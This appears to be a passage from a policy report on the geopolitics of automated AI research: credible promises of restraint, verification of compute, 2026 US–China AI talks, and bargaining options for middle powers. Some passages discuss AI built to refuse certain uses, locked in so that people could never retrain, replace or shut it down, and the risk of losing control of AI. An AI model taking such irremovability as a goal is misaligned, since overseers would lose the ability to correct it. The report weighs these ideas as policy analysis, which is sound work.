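| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Staking its reputation on a public pledge | Only if the penalty exceeds the gains from trampling |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign military base | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | Only if the deposit is large enough |

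The paper's appendix shows why a leader can't prove its restraint through sunk costs. Suppose war would cost the leader 5, and trampling its rival would be worth 10 to an aggressive leader but nothing to a restrained one. Suppose also that the lagging state will attack unless the leader pays a fee to show good faith. A restrained leader would pay up to 5 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 15, because it would both avoid the war and get to trample its rival later. An aggressive leader would therefore pay any fee that a restrained one would, so the lagging state learns nothing from the payment.

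Tying hands, which means attaching a penalty to breaking a promise, can work with the same numbers. An aggressive leader would gain 10 by breaking the promise, so a penalty of 12 would be enough to make it keep its word, and the lagging state would not have to know which type of leader it faced. If the penalty were only 3, an aggressive leader would break the promise and still be 7 better off.

A penalty large enough to make the leading state keep its promise is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Patell and Guest think the leading state would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of just outgrowing its rivals, but they doubt this would be enough to restrain it.

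### Deposits and locks

The leader could back its promise with a reducible cost by placing valuable assets with a third party, which would keep or destroy them if the leader broke the promise. This penalty would not rely on anyone's disapproval. Money is a poor choice because the leader could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips, which the leader could house in a country it does not control and keep using remotely, so the deposit would never have to end.

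A deposit of chips would have to be very large to matter. In the earlier growth model with λ = 0.5, a leader that lost a fifth of its chips would take only 12% longer to complete each stage of progress. Losing half would slow it more, but no government today would let a foreign state hold half of its country's AI chips. The leader might also take the chips back by force. But the host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so the leader would have to strike the host and its intended victim at the same time.

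A more ambitious idea is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes trampling impossible. The leader could build AI without the dangerous abilities, or AI that refused to use them even when its operator asked. The second approach could begin with model specifications, the documents in which developers define how their AI should behave. Writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into them would be a useful signal, but there are several obstacles to turning it into a guarantee:

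- Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with the model weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse.
- AI that only did general scientific research could still invent things that the leader's armed forces could use to trample a rival.
- AI with the guarantee might help to build a successor without it. To prevent this, each generation would have to pass the guarantee on to the next.

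The last of these matters most for automated research, because AI would build its own successors. Patell and Guest also warn that locking in AI's behaviour for generations could make mistakes impossible to correct. A guarantee against one danger could therefore increase the risk of losing control of AI.

The leader could put locks on weapons as well. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its operator would have an incentive to unlock it by faking an attack, and an enemy would try to hide a real one. A weapon that shut down when it entered another country's airspace would be simpler, because it would only need to detect its own location. Neither would reassure a rival much unless such weapons made up a large part of the leader's arsenal.

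A leader could also arrange for its own assets to shut down automatically if it struck first. For example, its military data centres could lose power. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. A shutdown triggered by a false alarm could be disastrous, but an override would also let an aggressive leader escape the shutdown.

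Some measures need no new technology. The US Congress could demand a say before any first strike, and the president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. A law giving Congress that say would have to be worded to cover attacks by AI, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week.

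### Why uncertainty makes restraint easier

Patell and Guest are pessimistic about promises of restraint if a rival is sure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival doubts some of this. A promise then only has to lower the rival's fear enough to make an attack unattractive.

In the earlier example, a lagging state found each of three claims 80% likely, so their combined chance was 51%, just high enough for it to attack. If a promise lowered the chance that the United States would use its advantage to trample others from 80% to 75%, the combined chance would fall to 48%, enough to prevent the attack. If the state were certain that the United States could and would gain such an advantage, the promise would have to lower the chance of its being used that way to below 50%, which is much harder.

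A promise of restraint may need to last only until the lagging state catches up. If that state expects to catch up in three years, it needs to trust the leader only for those three years. A promise is least useful if the lagging state believes its disadvantage will be permanent.

However, showing restraint can also increase fear. If Washington announced special rules for weapons invented by AI, Beijing might conclude that the United States was about to have such weapons. A promise from the American government might also do little good if private companies controlled the best AI, though rivals may not see much difference between the government and the companies. Patell and Guest cite a study that found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private developer, as an extension of American power.

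### The case for keeping options open

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, published in September 2026, argues that the United States should keep its options open. A government that thinks this way has reason to avoid binding itself, because it can't be sure what AI will make possible, whether its rivals will keep their side of a bargain or which abilities it will need for defence. Patell and Guest themselves acknowledge that a state that learns to make binding promises could face pressure to make unreasonable ones.

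In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for safety work during an intelligence explosion. The United States could then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China might start a preventive war first, and that an American government might not choose to use its lead for safety.

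Patell and Guest reply that restraint is in the leader's own interest. The leader would give up only the ability to destroy its rivals' independence, and in return would face less risk of a very damaging war. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

This answer is good for a promise that bans only trampling, but weaker for broad limits on AI research, which would also affect medicine and defence. Flexibility also has a drawback, because the lagging state has to fear every option the leader keeps. The leader can most easily give up options it does not expect to use, such as launching a first strike without congressional approval.

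### What inspectors would have to check

A promise about how the leader will behave in future is hard to check in advance. An agreement on automated research is more practical to verify, but inspectors would still have to establish four things:

1. How much compute each side has, and where it is
2. What each side is using it for
3. How much of the research AI does
4. Whether anyone is running a secret project

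The amount of compute is the easiest to check, because large data centres are conspicuous and inspectors could compare them with chip sales records. Inspectors would still have to find many data centres that are missing from public surveys such as Epoch AI's.

Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. Engineers have proposed chips that could enforce agreed limits by themselves, but *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that these may take several years to develop.

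Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research only within a wide range. Chinese inspectors in California, or American ones in Beijing, would probably learn less. With better access, they might also learn more about how to build better AI, which gives both sides a reason to keep them out.

Secret projects are difficult to rule out but might be slow. Suppose both sides agreed to stop, and one secretly continued with 5% of its chips. With λ = 0.5, the hidden project would run at 22% of the old pace and gain 2.7 months of progress in a year. If research depended mainly on experiments, the project would gain less than three weeks. So even if inspectors missed a small project for a year, the cheater would gain much less than today's seven-month lead. The danger would be greater if one more improvement were enough to set off an intelligence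 explosion. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, so counting chips would provide only temporary safety.

*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic. It argues that verification has worked in the past when inspectors could easily tell the banned activity from civilian work and the activity was not part of the wider economy, and that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. A huge government project in its own buildings may meet them, but today's automated research does not, because it takes place inside commercial companies and uses models much like those they sell.

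For now, the two governments could probably verify limits on the largest data centres if they allowed inspections, but they could not reliably verify a limit on how much research AI does.

### The US–China talks

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to any of the four bargains. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. The *Washington Examiner*'s *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for September as the first on AI under the Trump administration.

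At a three-day summit in Washington that month, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The governments also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because the two leaders had agreed to use the term that way. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, describes the dialogue's subject as the risks and benefits of AI.

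Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xiong's report for Chinese state media, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) contrasted this with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. But the next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs, who adds that China's record of the meeting gives few details.

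The clearest result concerns weapons: Trump and Xi both wanted a human involved in every major military operation, according to US Treasury Secretary Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports his view that American laboratories must keep their lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Human involvement could reduce the risk that a software error starts a war. It would not slow automated research, and it would be hard to verify, because even a person who approves an AI's plan in five seconds counts as involved.

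Chips and export controls were among the disputes that the Shenzhen meeting left unresolved, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### Pacing proposals and Chinese suspicion

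American AI companies have made more specific proposals than either government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The United States could accept one such delay without China's agreement, because three months is less than half of its present lead. But if two models a year each had to wait three months, and each wait held up progress for its full length, American companies would lose six months a year. A Chinese competitor that did not wait could erase a seven-month lead in about 14 months.

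On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied for Anthropic that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity would be even harder to use in a treaty, because each side would have to let the other test its best unreleased models on text that neither had used in training.

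Limits like these would be better for a lagging state than a freeze, because it could catch up while the leader waited. If they applied only to American companies, China would benefit without giving anything up. If the United States asked China to accept them too, Chinese leaders would have to decide whether the limits were a safety measure or a way to hold China back.

Many Chinese commentators already suspect the second. In July, Asia Times reported that state media and commentators thought Washington had sought the AI talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected tighter American controls on Chinese AI. The new chip restrictions in November fit that prediction. But the United States has also loosened some controls and allows Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips under licence, so its policy has not been consistent containment.

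Beijing seems to take the danger seriously despite its suspicion of American motives. *Qiushi* published its article warning of an intelligence explosion days before the Shenzhen meeting, though jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take its key phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst". But a government that fears uncontrolled AI may still refuse a pause that would leave it permanently behind.

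An agreement that addressed this suspicion would probably have to include chips. The United States could ease its export controls in return for inspections of large Chinese data centres, and open its own data centres to Chinese inspectors. China would gain compute and a better view of American progress, while the United States would learn how Chinese companies used the chips. But if the agreement collapsed, China would keep the chips and could use them to race.

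## Options for states without frontier AI

Germany, Japan, Canada and most other middle powers are not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing. They cannot win the race to automate AI research, and none of them alone can credibly threaten to stop it. They can still try to influence how the winner treats them, and the main proposals fall into four groups.

| Strategy | What it requires | What it protects against | How it fails |
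|---|---|---|---|
| Align with a superpower | Something the patron wants | Losing access to frontier AI | The patron loses, or no longer needs its ally |
| Hold scarce inputs | A product the leader cannot soon replace | Being cut off or ignored | The leader retaliates or finds a substitute |
| Build frontier AI together | About $500 billion, chips and lasting unity | Dependence on either superpower | Members defect, or the project falls too far behind |
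| Press for an agreement | A coalition willing to bear economic losses | Domination by the winner and loss of control of AI | At least one superpower refuses |

The best choice depends partly on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) sorts possible futures by the speed of progress and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best AI and cheap alternatives. If progress is slow and the premium is small, a country can buy ordinary AI and concentrate on using it well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can win this race to use AI well. If progress is fast and the premium is large, as it might be once AI does the research, the United States has the means and the motive to restrict access to its best models. Supply-chain leverage is most valuable in that case, though Winter-Levy and colleagues think it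 would help in almost any future.

### The vassal's wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which a lagging state allies itself with a contender in the AI race. The strategy succeeds only if this patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a great-power war and then respects its ally's sovereignty. If the patron had a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of meeting each of the other three conditions, the chance of meeting all four would be only 31%.

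This makes the wager look worse than it is, because a great-power war or an uncontrolled superintelligence would hurt neutral countries too. Taking sides mainly changes how the winner treats a country. Suppose neither disaster happens, and the winner has an 80% chance of respecting the sovereignty of its own ally, a 60% chance of respecting that of a neutral country, and a 30% chance of respecting that of the loser's ally. If the patron has a 60% chance of winning, its ally has a 60% chance of staying sovereign, the same as a neutral country. In this example, taking sides is better than neutrality only if the patron's chance of winning is above 60%.

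An ally can try to get firmer terms for access to frontier AI, since informal access can end quickly. Winter-Levy and colleagues recount that the June 2026 shutdown came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced it would extend Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Chatham House advises governments to write down what each side owes the other and when either may suspend the deal, and to keep enough technical skill at home to leave it.

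### Trading help for guarantees

In a 2026 plan for middle powers, published by Forethought, Tom Davidson proposes that they explicitly trade their alignment with the United States for access to frontier AI. The United States might not beat China without Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chips and its allies' military and diplomatic support. In return, Davidson argues, allies should demand access on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. He also suggests that they host data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies and use so much AI that those companies would lose a lot of money by cutting them off.

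Allied help is worth most to the United States when its AI race with China is close. If that help would raise the American chance of winning from 50% to 65%, the United States should be willing to make large concessions to get it. If the United States already had a 95% chance, allies could add five percentage points at most. Automated research could therefore weaken allies' bargaining position just by widening the American lead over China.

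Allies would also need an alternative if the United States refused, and Davidson thinks the only one is China. They would have to be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, an idea Davidson admits is far outside mainstream politics. The threat would be hard to believe from a country that relies on American troops for its defence.

A bargain struck early might not last once the United States had superintelligence and no longer needed its allies. Davidson's most drastic remedy is to give allies kill switches for American data centres, which they could use if Washington withdrew access. The allies would then keep their leverage after their chips and diplomatic support had lost their value. But the United States would have to give foreign governments the power to destroy its most valuable infrastructure, and a false alarm or a hacker might trigger the switches.

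If US allies fell hopelessly behind, Davidson suggests they demand that superintelligence be built to refuse to help any government crush them. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked and would give up only the option of conquest. But the guarantee would be fully binding only if the United States could never retrain, replace or destroy the AI, which would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI. Davidson concedes that this might seem insane to Americans. Inspectors could not verify the guarantee by studying the training run alone, because they would also have to judge whether people could ever defeat the AI, which Davidson compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. A more realistic version would hand over control gradually, and allies would have to start pushing for it while they still had leverage.

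Some critics reject the whole approach. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that tying European industry to American AI laboratories would let the laboratories capture more of Europe's economy. This is a serious objection to Davidson's hope that a country protects itself by using a company's AI heavily. If a country relied on one company's AI for a fifth of its output but provided only 2% of the company's revenue, cutting ties would hurt the country far more than the company.

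### How long scarce inputs stay scarce

As AI gets cheaper, the things it cannot replace become more valuable. Leicht, in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, advises middle powers to specialise in these things and trade them for access to AI and military protection. If AI multiplies what factories can produce, for example, allies with factories give it more output to multiply. Suppose China has 200 units of industry, the United States 100 and its allies 50. To match Chinese output alone, the United States would need AI that made its factories twice as productive as China's. With its allies, their combined factories would need to be only a third more productive than China's.

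One objection is that better AI would also help the leader replace its allies. Leicht thinks this is not certain, especially if both superpowers are busy racing each other. How easily the leader could replace its allies also varies by the input they supply. The rough judgements below are based on what a replacement would take.

| Input | Some of the holders | How long the leverage might last |
|---|---|---|
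| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan | Years, but perhaps months once AI and robots can build substitutes |
| Advanced chips | Taiwan, South Korea | Until the leader has enough factories of its own |
| Raw materials | Countries with mines and refineries | Years, unless AI finds substitutes |
| Industrial data | Germany, Japan, Israel, Singapore | Briefly, because a buyer can keep a copy |
| Production plants | Germany, Japan, Italy | Until the leader has robot factories |
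| Clinical trials | Many countries | Little leverage, even though trials remain slow |

An input can stay scarce without giving anyone much power, as with clinical trials. Even a superintelligence might have to wait years to learn whether a drug has long-term side effects, but the United States could run the trials with its own patients and hospitals. Another country could offer faster approval or cheaper trials, which the United States would find useful but could easily do without.

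A growing market share may bring a state more income than leverage. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years, according to the University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026). Even at 8%, its customers could still turn to the suppliers of the other 92%.

Governments can also lose control of a bottleneck by letting a foreign company buy it. Britain allowed Google to buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss and recommends giving governments the power to block such sales.

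### What the ASML threat is worth

The Netherlands controls perhaps the strongest bottleneck. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could threaten to stop deliveries unless the US government guaranteed it access to frontier AI.

The threat would take effect slowly because chip factories could keep using the machines they already had. In an invented example, American developers have 100 units of AI chips and expect to add 100, 150 and 225 over the next three years. Without new machines, they add only 100 a year. If ASML also stops servicing the old machines, which need regular maintenance, the developers add 50, 25 and then 12.5. The table uses the earlier growth model with λ = 0.5 and shows research speed as a percentage of what it would have been with all the planned chips.

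| After the cut-off | No new machines | No new machines or servicing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 87% |
| 2 years | 93% | 71% |
| 3 years | 83% | 57% |

These losses would be serious before automation, when the race might last several more years. Selling the Netherlands access to a model would hurt the United States much less, so the threat might persuade it to sell. The threat would be far less likely to make the United States abandon superintelligence, which it might value more than several years' supply of machines.

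The threat would be much weaker once AI research was automated. An intelligence explosion that took less than a year could run mainly on chips already in data centres. The leader could also replace ASML sooner. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that superpowers could build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". If that meant five years, half for design and half for construction, AI that designed ten times as fast would cut the total to two years and nine months. If robots also built five times as fast, the total would fall to nine months.

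The United States could retaliate long before then. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, points out that an ASML division in San Diego builds the machines' light source. If Washington blocked exports of the light source, ASML could not finish new EUV machines for anyone. That would make the dispute ruinous for ASML, though it would not get American chipmakers the machines they needed. Washington could also use its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology, to block ASML's sales elsewhere. Outside the chip industry, it could impose tariffs or threaten to reduce its military protection.

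An embargo would also have to include Taiwan, because TSMC makes most of the best American AI chips there. TSMC is ASML's largest customer, and Casteels notes that Europe provided less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025. The Netherlands would therefore have to give up most of the business of ASML, its most valuable company, and quarrel with several friendly countries.

So far, the United States has used ASML as leverage against China more than the Netherlands has used it against any country. In 2019, before any EUV machine had reached China, American officials persuaded the Dutch government not to renew an export licence, according to IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*. The Dutch government restricted exports of some older machines in 2023, again under American pressure. In June 2026, the US commerce secretary told ASML that an EUV machine might be operating in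 China, which the company denied (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go further. It would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their equipment. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch foreign ministry called such reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). In late November the Dutch trade minister told parliament he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, they may consider countermeasures, according to Ma's *Dutch pushback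 over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026), a Chinese state media report that cites Reuters.

The dispute suggests a cheaper form of leverage than an embargo. American controls on China work better with Dutch help, so the Netherlands could ask for AI access in return for cooperating. If Washington refused, the Netherlands could stop cooperating and ASML would sell more machines, whereas an embargo would reduce its sales. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* is optimistic about such leverage because the United States depends on partners with interests of their own. The MATCH Act would weaken this leverage by letting Washington impose the controls without Dutch consent.

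### A joint frontier project

Middle powers would not need to bargain for access to frontier AI if they had their own. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that a coalition could build it for about $500 billion over four years, but claims only that this figure is the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
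| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Supercomputers and rented compute to start with | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

This averages about $125 billion a year. For comparison, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that five large American technology companies will make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026. The project could spend less because it would not have to serve billions of customers while developing its first models.

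Leicht would begin with the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea have much to contribute but might prefer to keep their separate deals with Washington. Researchers would run the project like a private AI company, and a senior official from each country would deal with the governments. Members would commit most of their money in advance so they could not easily leave. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) also favours a joint project, and cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. Both show that countries can share a large technical project, but neither had to catch a competitor improving every month.

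The project would need American chips, and Washington could block their export. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, materials and possibly memory chips if the United States did so. Nvidia, which sells the AI chips and depends on these supplies, would then have reason to lobby for the project. Leicht thinks Washington might tolerate a project it expected to fail, but the protection would weaken if the project began to succeed. Using their best bargaining power to defend the project would also leave members with less for securing access to American models.

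Automated research makes the timing harder still. The project would hire researchers from American companies partly for what they know, but each will know less as those companies restrict access to their secrets and AI does more of the work. It would also need American coding agents until it had good ones of its own, and the suppliers could refuse to sell them. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. If it started 30 points behind on Epoch's index, with the frontier rising by 14 points a year, it would have to improve by 29 points a year to catch up in that time. If automation doubled the leader's pace, the project would have to improve by 43 points a year.

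Leicht opposes a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier, arguing that second-best AI will not protect anyone if Washington withholds its best AI, and that buying American models is cheaper if it does not. This argument is too strict, because the damage from a cut-off depends on how good the substitute is. A model six months behind would not stop the best hackers, but it could keep hospitals and tax offices running, which would make American threats to cut off access less frightening.

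Leicht predicts that "none of this will happen", because cautious governments would have to stake their finances on a speculative bet. In a reply, *The Future's Not Set*, guywj warns that Leicht's essay could become an argument for doing nothing. Middle powers could instead pool the bottlenecks they control to bargain for access to frontier AI. That would cost much less, but it would depend on their staying united. If six members each independently had a 90% chance of resisting American offers to leave, the chance that all six stayed would be only 53%.

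### Pressing for an agreement

Middle powers have more to gain than either superpower from limits on superintelligence, since they have no chance of winning the race to build it. They have little power to impose such limits alone. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that a country withholding chip supplies would delay AI programmes but not stop them. It also argues that nuclear threats by countries such as Britain and France would be too vague, and too irreversible if carried out, to deter reliably.

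A coalition could do more. Some supporters of this approach want an agreement that would take effect once its members accounted for a fifth of the world's economic output and population. Members would punish dangerous AI research with export controls and bans on importing AI services, and eventually with complete economic isolation.

The penalties might not have to be enormous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on a superintelligence moratorium, finds that under some conditions stopping is in a superpower's own interest. In the earlier example of a trust dilemma, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each state, and racing alone was worth 5 minus the expected harm from losing control. For a government that puts the risk of losing control at 5%, racing alone is worth 4.5. A coalition that could impose a penalty of 0.6 would reduce that to 3.9, making restraint the better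 choice as long as the other superpower also held back.

That condition is a problem because most rich middle powers have closer ties to the United States than to China. If their pressure slowed only American developers, China could catch up with them or overtake them. The coalition would have to find penalties that hurt both countries, but Beijing may be willing to bear heavy losses to avoid falling behind.

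Members of a middle-power coalition would also be tempted to make separate deals. *Why middle power coalition strategies fail against great powers* cites countries' failure to coordinate a response to American tariff threats, when each had an incentive to give way and protect itself. It recommends cooperation on narrower issues within existing alliances.

A narrower aim is to find out what the leading laboratories have built. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, Bello (2026) urged Canada and the EU to use their autumn summit in Montreal to demand visibility into unreleased models. This would cost AI companies much less than a halt and could give other governments some warning. In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, Tapscott (2026) reports that Canadian foreign-policy experts proposed a "Middle Power Charter" before the same summit, on defending democracies'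 independence and cooperating on essential technologies.

Even the vocabulary is in dispute. The US government has urged its partners to call AI "super intelligence", and Bello warns that if the term covers every AI system, it can no longer mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks. In October the International Monetary Fund's steering committee avoided both terms and referred to "advanced intelligence technologies". A treaty would need a technical definition that does not depend on either name.

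### What governments have done so far

Most governments have combined several small measures instead of committing to one strategy. Japan uses American chips, cloud services and frontier models while funding Japanese-language models for its own government, which Chatham House calls hedging. Britain's Sovereign AI unit invests in companies much as a venture capital fund does, and the Bennett School gives the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs as an example. Canada has chosen domestic computing capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. It has also formed an AI alliance with Germany (Hogg 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*).

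The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing. It plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 advanced chips each. Together they would have about a sixth of the 3 million chips that Leicht thinks a frontier project would need. They could support research and run public services, but not match a leading American developer. Brookings doubts that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars will change much. It recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses, where security and legal control matter more than price.

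Some countries may have more to offer by hosting American data centres, as the United Arab Emirates already does. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, getting a data centre running quickly matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American centre more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, a country that could connect a gigawatt of data centres a year sooner than its competitors would save the centres' owners about $5 billion, and could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return.
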